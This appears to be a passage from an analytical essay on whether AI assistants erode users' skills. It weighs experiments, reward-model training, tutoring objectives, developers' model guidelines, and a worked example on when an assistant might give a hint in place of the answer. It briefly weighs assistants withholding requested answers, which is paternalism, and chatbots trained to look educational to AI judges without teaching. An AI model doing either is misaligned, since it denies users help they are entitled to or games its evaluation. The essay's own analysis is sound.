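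Rationing help is a third option. The logic-puzzle experiment produced only weak evidence that charging more for help improved learning. In the chess-training study, players who could ask for help whenever they liked ended up worse off than players who got tips only at key moments chosen by the software. A chess player in a difficult position is tempted to ask for help just when working it out would teach her most, though someone learning from a textbook may know better than the software when she needs an explanation.

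### Spaced practice over seven weeks

Most of these experiments tested people within hours, but Akgun and Toker followed 89 students in a US statistics course for seven weeks. Their study is therefore one of the more useful tests of whether a design has lasting effects. All the students first attempted questions with an AI that probed their reasoning and withheld solutions, and then had the same teaching. They were then randomly assigned to one of three forms of practice with the AI, in three sessions spread over the seven weeks.

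| Practice sessions | Students | Final test (out of 100) | Effort (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions adapted to earlier answers, with feedback | 27 | 78.2 | 0.85 |
| The same questions for everyone, no feedback | 28 | 74.6 | 0.74 |
| Students asked the AI whatever they liked | 34 | 67.3 | 0.49 |

Students given adapted questions did 0.92 SD better than students with free use. Two raters scored effort by reading the conversations and judging how seriously students had engaged. The conversations were about equally long in all three groups, so the better results did not seem to require longer sessions.

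Fixed questions produced about two-thirds of the advantage, but neither their lead over free use (p = 0.07) nor the further gain from adapting them was statistically significant. A list of questions without feedback hardly needs AI, since a teacher could hand it out on paper. Decades of research on retrieval practice (recalling material from memory instead of rereading it) suggest that this would work. The safest conclusion is that students remember more when they have to recall the material, regardless of where the questions come from.

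The study can't show whether AI practice beats practice without AI, because every group used AI. Students' scores on the first test also had almost no relationship to their scores on the last, even though the two were parallel versions of the same test. This suggests that the test, which had only 14 questions, was a noisy measure. Akgun and Toker excluded students who didn't follow the procedures but don't report how many came from each group, so the retrieval groups may have been left with only their more diligent members.

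Personalising the order of practice problems may help beginners most. The Hechinger Report describes a trial by Chung and colleagues in which Taiwanese high-school students all used the same AI tutor for Python, but some got problems in a personalised order and others in a fixed order from easy to hard. Students new to Python gained more from the personalised order, while experienced students did just as well with the fixed one. All of them had volunteered for an optional course, so they were probably more willing to practise than most students.

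### Scheduled work without AI

Professionals usually can't replace an AI tool with an AI tutor, because their patients and clients need the best available result. The usual proposal is to have them do some of their work without AI, just as airlines let pilots fly by hand. Some Anthropic engineers already do this by choice.

In randomised trials, detection software raised the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy by about 8 percentage points. A clinic that switched it off for one procedure in ten to keep its doctors in practice would therefore find an adenoma in about 8 fewer patients per 1,000 colonoscopies. If the benefit were only 3 points, as seen in Poland, the difference would be about 3 patients per 1,000. Many of the missed growths would be tiny and might never have caused harm, but a patient could reasonably ask why her procedure should be one of those done without the software.

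The benefit is much less certain. Suppose that working with AI gives a doctor half as much practice as working alone. In the skill-stock model, an expert's skill would eventually fall from 100 to 50 if they always used AI, and to 55 if they worked alone a tenth of the time. That gain is small, but every hour of practice counts equally in the model. If a few well-spaced sessions preserve most of a skill, as the research on spacing would suggest, the gain could be much larger.

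The Polish clinics in effect had such a schedule, because the software was off on some days, but unaided detection still fell. If it fell because doctors stopped looking as hard on those days, adding more days without the software would not have fixed the problem and would have exposed more patients to it. In Japan, doctors who also worked both with and without the software showed no clear decline. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided work, so a useful trial would randomly assign clinics to switch the software off for different shares of procedures, for example none, a tenth or a third.

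In some jobs, people can practise without giving up the AI's help. A radiologist can record her own reading of an X-ray before the software shows its marks. This answer-first design takes extra time, but it gives her feedback on every case and lets the patient benefit from both readings. It is harder to use in colonoscopy, where the doctor would have to inspect the bowel twice, though she could practise on recorded videos instead.

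The main drawback of having office staff practise without AI is the extra time it takes, which grows as AI improves. If AI cuts a task from 60 minutes to 40, doing one task in ten without it adds 5% to the total time. If an agent cuts a task from eight hours to one, the same schedule adds 70%. Few employers would accept that, so firms with the most capable AI would probably need to use short exercises that practise a specific skill, such as finding a fault in a familiar system, instead of having staff do whole projects by hand.

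## Whether assistants should be trained to protect users' skills

Study modes, set prompts and scheduled practice all leave the underlying assistant unchanged. Developers could instead train ordinary chatbots to take some account of what users will be able to do without them. This is hard because developers rarely find out what their users can do alone. It's also contentious because many users only want the answer.

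### What ratings reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust how it responds to people. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score, r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

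The developer then trains the assistant to give replies with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If this training works perfectly, the new chance of each reply is proportional to:

old chance × e^(r/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose someone asks for a spreadsheet formula, and the assistant can give either the finished formula or a hint. If 80% of raters prefer the formula, its score is 1.39 higher than the hint's. If the assistant gave each reply half the time before training, it would give the formula 94% of the time after training with β = 0.5.

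Suppose people who get the hint are three times as likely to be able to write the formula alone a month later. The assistant would still give the finished formula 94% of the time, because neither equation includes anything about the user after the conversation. The rater also may not be the person who needed the formula.

Ratings don't always work against learning. Raters may well prefer a formula with a clear explanation to a bare one, so ratings mainly discourage replies that leave work for the user. Asking users for ratings a month later wouldn't solve the problem, since people often misjudge how much they have learned, as the Turkish students did. Some training uses no raters and instead rewards, for example, code that passes automatic tests, but this doesn't account for the user's skill either.

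Liu and colleagues call today's assistants short-term collaborators. They say a mentor, by contrast, would eventually stop solving the coding problems a student keeps bringing and talk to the student about practice. The description seems fair, but their experiments don't show that rating-based training causes the harm, because they didn't compare GPT-5 with an assistant trained differently.

### Why developers have paid little attention to skill

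In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched technical documents published between 2022 and 2025 about seven families of AI models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude. The documents gave far less attention to deskilling and addiction than to hate speech, dangerous content or factual errors. Of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health, and none dealt with deskilling.

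These counts probably understate interest in the subject. Chalkidis and Søgaard looked for keywords in titles and abstracts, so they could have missed a paper on over-reliance that measured the same thing. The conferences they searched also didn't include many trials of unaided skill, which appeared in economics, medicine and education.

Their explanations are more useful than the counts, though they say these explanations are largely their own perception. One is that some harms are easier to see than others. A reviewer can recognise a hateful reply by reading it, but can't detect a loss of skill from a single reply. Detecting that loss requires following a person across many conversations, which ordinary safety testing doesn't do.

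They also point to commercial incentives, which seem less clear-cut. A user who can't work without an assistant is a reliable customer, but tutoring also keeps people in a conversation for longer, and schools will pay for it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise for benefit to users, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. A company could do that and still leave its users less skilled, if they got their answers quickly and left satisfied.

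### Putting later skill into the objective

In principle, a developer can train an assistant to protect users' skills by adding a term for their later skill to the reward. The developer then has to estimate that skill, and researchers have tried doing so with tests on real people, simulated students and teachers' judgment.

Buçinca and colleagues studied real people in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024), which Liu and colleagues cite. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from records of past interactions instead of by experimenting on new users. The program learned which kind of decision support to give each person and when, rather than how to write replies. The kinds of support included a recommendation with an explanation and no help at all. The researchers trained some versions to make people's decisions more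 accurate and others to help people learn more about the task.

In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those given the accuracy versions made more accurate decisions than people with any other kind of support. The learning versions significantly improved learning only some of the time. Accuracy is probably easier to optimise because each decision gives immediate feedback, while learning builds up over many decisions and can be seen only in a later test. The experiments used a simple task with a built-in test, so learning is likely to be even harder to optimise in a general chatbot.

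Simulated students are much cheaper. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a small language model as a maths tutor by having it talk to another model that played the student. In simplified form, its reward was:

reward = share of attempts the student gets right afterwards − λ × (1 if the teaching was bad, otherwise 0)

The tutor was penalized when an AI judge decided that it had taught badly, which included giving away the answer. Without the penalty, a tutor that stated the answer would score highly, because the simulated student can use anything in the conversation. For example, if stating the answer raised the student's success rate from 60% to 95%, the tutor would gain by doing so whenever the penalty, λ, was below 0.35. By changing λ, the researchers could trade the student's success against the quality of the teaching. Their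 tutor performed about as well as much larger commercial models.

However, the simulated student doesn't forget, get bored or open another chatbot. Its success shows that the conversation contained enough help to solve the problem, but not that a teenager could solve a similar one a week later.

Google's LearnLM team instead had experts on teaching judge its model. For *LearnLM* (2024), the team trained a version of Gemini to follow instructions about how to teach, such as a teacher's request to withhold answers, without fixing one definition of good teaching for everyone. The experts preferred its tutoring to GPT-4o's by an average of 31% on the team's scale of preference strength, to Claude 3.5's by 11%, and to that of the version of Gemini it was based on by 13%. The gain in the Sierra Leone classes is better evidence than these ratings that such a tutor can teach, but it doesn't show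 that the tutor teaches better than ordinary Gemini.

Developers can also test whether a chatbot teaches after it has been trained. They might give it hundreds of requests from invented users who want to learn something, and have a second AI model score whether each reply encourages learning or just gives the result. Such tests are cheap enough to run on every new model. But a developer who trained a chatbot to score well on them would get one that sounds like a tutor, and students can use such a chatbot without learning anything extra, as happened in Munich.

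### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies publish long documents describing how their models should behave, and Anthropic uses its own in training Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) define helpfulness as more than following instructions or pleasing the user. They want Claude to consider what someone is asking for, the goal behind the request, and the person's right to make decisions about their own life. They also want Claude to give weight to the person's long-term flourishing, "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

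In the constitution, Askell and colleagues accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. The case is different if she has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on Claude isn't in her interest. They also insist that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe and usually has a downside.

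This is easy to apply to a student who says she wants to learn, but much harder when Claude has to infer what is good for someone from a few short requests, and reasonable people would disagree about when it applies.

OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Human agency is one of the new version's five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, lists support for users' own understanding and decisions among the new principles.

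The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI on the problem of ratings in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in cases they didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI concludes that the model should raise things the person may have overlooked and help them think, but should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually choose as a choice they have made.

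OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The email example arguably has this problem, since nearly everyone would want a warning before sending it. It is much less obvious whether people who ask for a spreadsheet formula also want a lesson in how to write it.

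The guidance on agency is also a default, so a user who wants only the answer should be able to get it. Students using the tutor in the Turkish study did not have that option.

Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick reports, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. Readers also can't tell from a written principle how much weight training gives to users' later skills when they conflict with what raters like.

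### The third spreadsheet formula

Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot for a formula that adds up the North region's March sales from a table, and it gives her one that uses the SUMIFS function. The next week she asks for a formula for the South in April, and the week after that for the East in May. Both times, she could have changed two words in the first formula instead.

The assistant could give her the third formula. It could also add two sentences explaining that the first part is the column to add up, and that each later pair is a column and the value to look for in it. Or it could withhold the formula, remind her how the last one worked and ask her to adapt it.

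To compare these replies, we can use:

value = help now + w × later skill

Help now is the number of minutes the reply saves her today. Later skill is how much the reply raises her chance of being able to write such a formula alone next month, in units of 10 percentage points. The weight w is therefore the number of minutes saved today that would be worth as much as a 10-point increase. All the numbers here are invented.

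| Reply | Minutes saved today | Increase in later chance | Value if w = 0 | Value if w = 1 | Value if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula only | 10 | 0 points | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Formula with explanation | 9 | 20 points | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Hint only | 4 | 50 points | 4 | 9 | 14 |

The bare formula is best if w is below 0.5, the explanation is best from there up to about 1.7, and withholding is best above that. Withholding is better than the bare formula from 1.2, so leaving the explanation out of the comparison makes the case for withholding look stronger than it is.

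We can estimate w from how often she will need the skill. Say she would lose 15 minutes each time she had to work without AI and couldn't write the formula. A 10-point increase saves her an average of 1.5 minutes each time she has to work without AI. If she expects that to happen twice before she forgets what she learned, w is 3 and she is better off with the hint. If she has only a one-in-five chance of it happening once, w is 0.3 and she is better off taking the formula. These figures leave out any benefit from being able to spot a wrong formula and any pleasure she takes in knowing how to write one.

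Withholding the formula is a much worse option if users can get it from another chatbot. Suppose half of the people who get a hint do this, save 8 minutes instead of 10, and learn nothing. Withholding then saves 6 minutes and adds 25 points on average, so it beats the explanation only if w is above 6. If 60% leave, withholding adds no more skill than the explanation and saves less time, so the explanation is better however much we value skill.

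The explanation has a weakness too, because she may not read it, just as the accountants rarely read theirs. If she skips it, she learns nothing from it and spends a moment scrolling past it.

In the Trio trial that Anthropic describes, the three programmers who asked for code and explanations together took 4.5 minutes longer than the four who delegated everything, and scored 29 points higher. The groups were too small and self-selected to show that the explanations caused the difference. If they did, each 10 points took about 1.6 extra minutes, which would be well worth the time for someone who expects to use Trio for years.

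### Who should set the weight

The worker is the obvious person to set w, because she makes the effort to learn and gets most of the benefit. An assistant can't infer w from her behaviour, because three requests may mean that she needs these formulas often and would gain from learning to write them, or that she has already decided not to bother. The simplest solution is to give her the formula and offer, in one line, to show her how to adapt it. If she says no, the assistant should remember that and stop offering. This would fit well with OpenAI's new guidance on using memories and past conversations to understand people's preferences.

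A school has a better claim than its students to set w for coursework, because coursework is meant to help them learn, and a student with a deadline tends to value a free hour tonight more than doing well on an exam next month. The school can also use exams to check whether it chose w well.

Employers should have a say when other people depend on the skill. If a doctor who would rather not practise without software misses a growth, most of the harm falls on the patient. But employers may also give skill too little weight, since losing it partly harms patients, clients or other firms. Regulators already require a minimum amount of practice in a few such jobs. Gan and Gan describe US rules under which a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before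 returning. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

AI companies' rules already leave room for schools and employers to protect users' skills. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI sets boundaries for its models, the businesses that build on them direct them within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to follow a business's reasonable product decisions without asking for reasons. A school could therefore set up a tutor that withholds solutions, and a law firm could have its trainees write a first draft before they see the AI's.

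Developers still have to choose a default value of w for users who haven't expressed a preference. They can't avoid this choice, because training on ratings alone in effect sets w to zero.

### Why later skill deserves some weight

Anthropic argues that as AI writes more code, people will still need the skills to catch its errors and oversee it where the stakes are high. This is why the Trio quiz tested understanding more than code-writing. The researchers expect the ability to write code from memory to matter less. By the same reasoning, the office worker should know which cells her formula adds up, but she can forget the order of SUMIFS's inputs.

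This argument supports protecting particular skills more than it supports making assistants less helpful in general. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation can preserve its ability to check work without preserving every task through which its staff learned to do so. Simulations and exercises may be able to replace those tasks, but someone has to test whether they work.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, but according to Gan and Gan it doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. An assistant that helped them practise would help fill that gap.

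AI can also become unavailable through outages, price rises, or rules that forbid its use with confidential data. This matters most for skills that people need urgently and can't relearn in time. It matters less for tasks like writing a spreadsheet formula, which can usually wait until the AI is available again.

Some skills are also necessary for learning others. Liu and colleagues accept that people can hand fractions and reading comprehension to a tool, but argue that a child who never masters them will struggle with algebra and critical reasoning. This is a good reason to protect children's learning, but it applies less to adults who learned the basics long ago, like many of the participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

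People also value their abilities for their own sake. Someone may want to write her own letters or do sums in her head even if AI will always be available to do it for her. This gives her a reason to set w higher than outages alone would justify, but it doesn't justify a developer doing the same for another user, who may be glad to stop doing both.

A more worrying argument is that using AI changes what people want. Liu and colleagues suspect that AI makes unaided work feel slow and tiring. If so, each task a person delegates makes delegating the next one more attractive. Users' preference for quick answers would then come partly from the assistant itself, and a developer couldn't cite that preference alone as proof that users are getting what they want. This argument is untested, but it is a plausible reason to ask people about their goals before they get used to delegating, or after a break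 from it.

### Why developers should be wary of acting on it

An adult who asks for a formula has usually decided that she wants a formula. Withholding it because she might be better off learning is paternalistic, even if that prediction is right. Liu and colleagues' comparison with a mentor only partly answers this objection, because a mentor and a student have agreed that the student is there to learn, and the mentor can see how she is progressing. A client who pays an accountant to do her taxes has made no such agreement and would be annoyed to be taught how to do them instead.

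A chatbot also affects far more people than a mentor does. A mentor who misjudges one student can change his approach when she complains, but a developer who trains a chatbot to withhold spreadsheet formulas by default applies that policy to people with urgent deadlines, people whose disabilities make typing painful, and experts who already know SUMIFS and are saving time.

Many skills will also be worth less as AI improves. In the formula example, if the worker expects to be without AI 0.2 times instead of twice, w falls from 3 to 0.3 and the best reply changes from a hint to a bare formula. The same can happen to any skill that people need only when AI fails or makes a mistake. It's hard to tell in advance which skills these will be, though. Learning too much takes some extra time, but people who learn too little may discover in an emergency that they lack a skill they need.

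The most practical objection is that developers can't observe how skilled users are later. A worker who stops asking for formulas may have learned to write them, switched to another chatbot or changed jobs. If developers treated fewer repeat requests as a sign of learning, they would also reward an assistant that annoyed users into leaving. They could instead score assistants using simulated students and AI judges, but those scores could keep rising while real users learned nothing.

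Developers could measure skills better by recruiting volunteers to take short tests without AI every few months. This would cost money, and the volunteers would probably care more about learning than most users do. Still, the tests would be enough to show whether one version of an assistant leaves people more capable than another, and medical researchers routinely rely on unrepresentative volunteers too.

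### Are user-facing fixes only "band-aids"?

Liu and colleagues think that measures such as limits on use or chatbots that teach by asking questions might help a little, but are "band-aids". They see the deeper problem as the enormous scale on which people are tempted to hand over their thinking to AI. They want developers to optimise for what people can do both with and without AI, as well as for short-term satisfaction.

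They have a point, because voluntary measures may miss the people who most need practice. But those people could leave an assistant that withheld answers by default for one that didn't. The first company to train its assistant this way would risk losing customers without removing the temptation to skip practice.

Their evidence also doesn't favour training over other measures. No experiment has yet compared an assistant trained for users' long-term ability with an ordinary one over several months. Their closest evidence is the pattern among people who used the chatbot for hints. They cite it as a reason to look further at chatbots that teach by asking questions, one of the measures they call band-aids.

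Chalkidis and Søgaard are more doubtful that companies will act by themselves. They propose that assistants give what they call critical AI feedback, which would prompt users to remember, pay attention and reflect, and also encourage users to spend time away from AI. They see no economic incentive for companies to do either, especially to encourage time away from AI, so they call for public information campaigns and regulation.

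Regulation makes sense where a loss of skill would endanger other people. The rules for reactor operators and pilots are a good model because they require practice without restricting the tools. An inspector can check how many shifts someone worked or how they did on a test. It would be much harder to check whether a chatbot had been educational enough, and a rule requiring chatbots to be educational would also apply to people with good reasons to want a quick answer.

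Leaving everything to users, schools and employers also has a drawback, because they can only choose among the behaviours that training makes possible. A teacher's instruction to withhold solutions is useless if the assistant provides them the third time a student asks. Without deciding which skills people should keep, developers can train an assistant to follow such instructions reliably, recognise when users have said they want to learn, and judge when a short explanation is worth offering.

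For adults who have expressed no preference, the best default seems to be a complete answer with an occasional, brief offer to explain. Users can easily ignore the offer, so it gives them no reason to switch to another assistant, but it may do little to protect their skills if most people ignore it. Developers could find out by randomly assigning users to an assistant with or without the offer, then testing volunteers from both groups without AI six months later. They should also count how many people in each group had stopped using the assistant by then.
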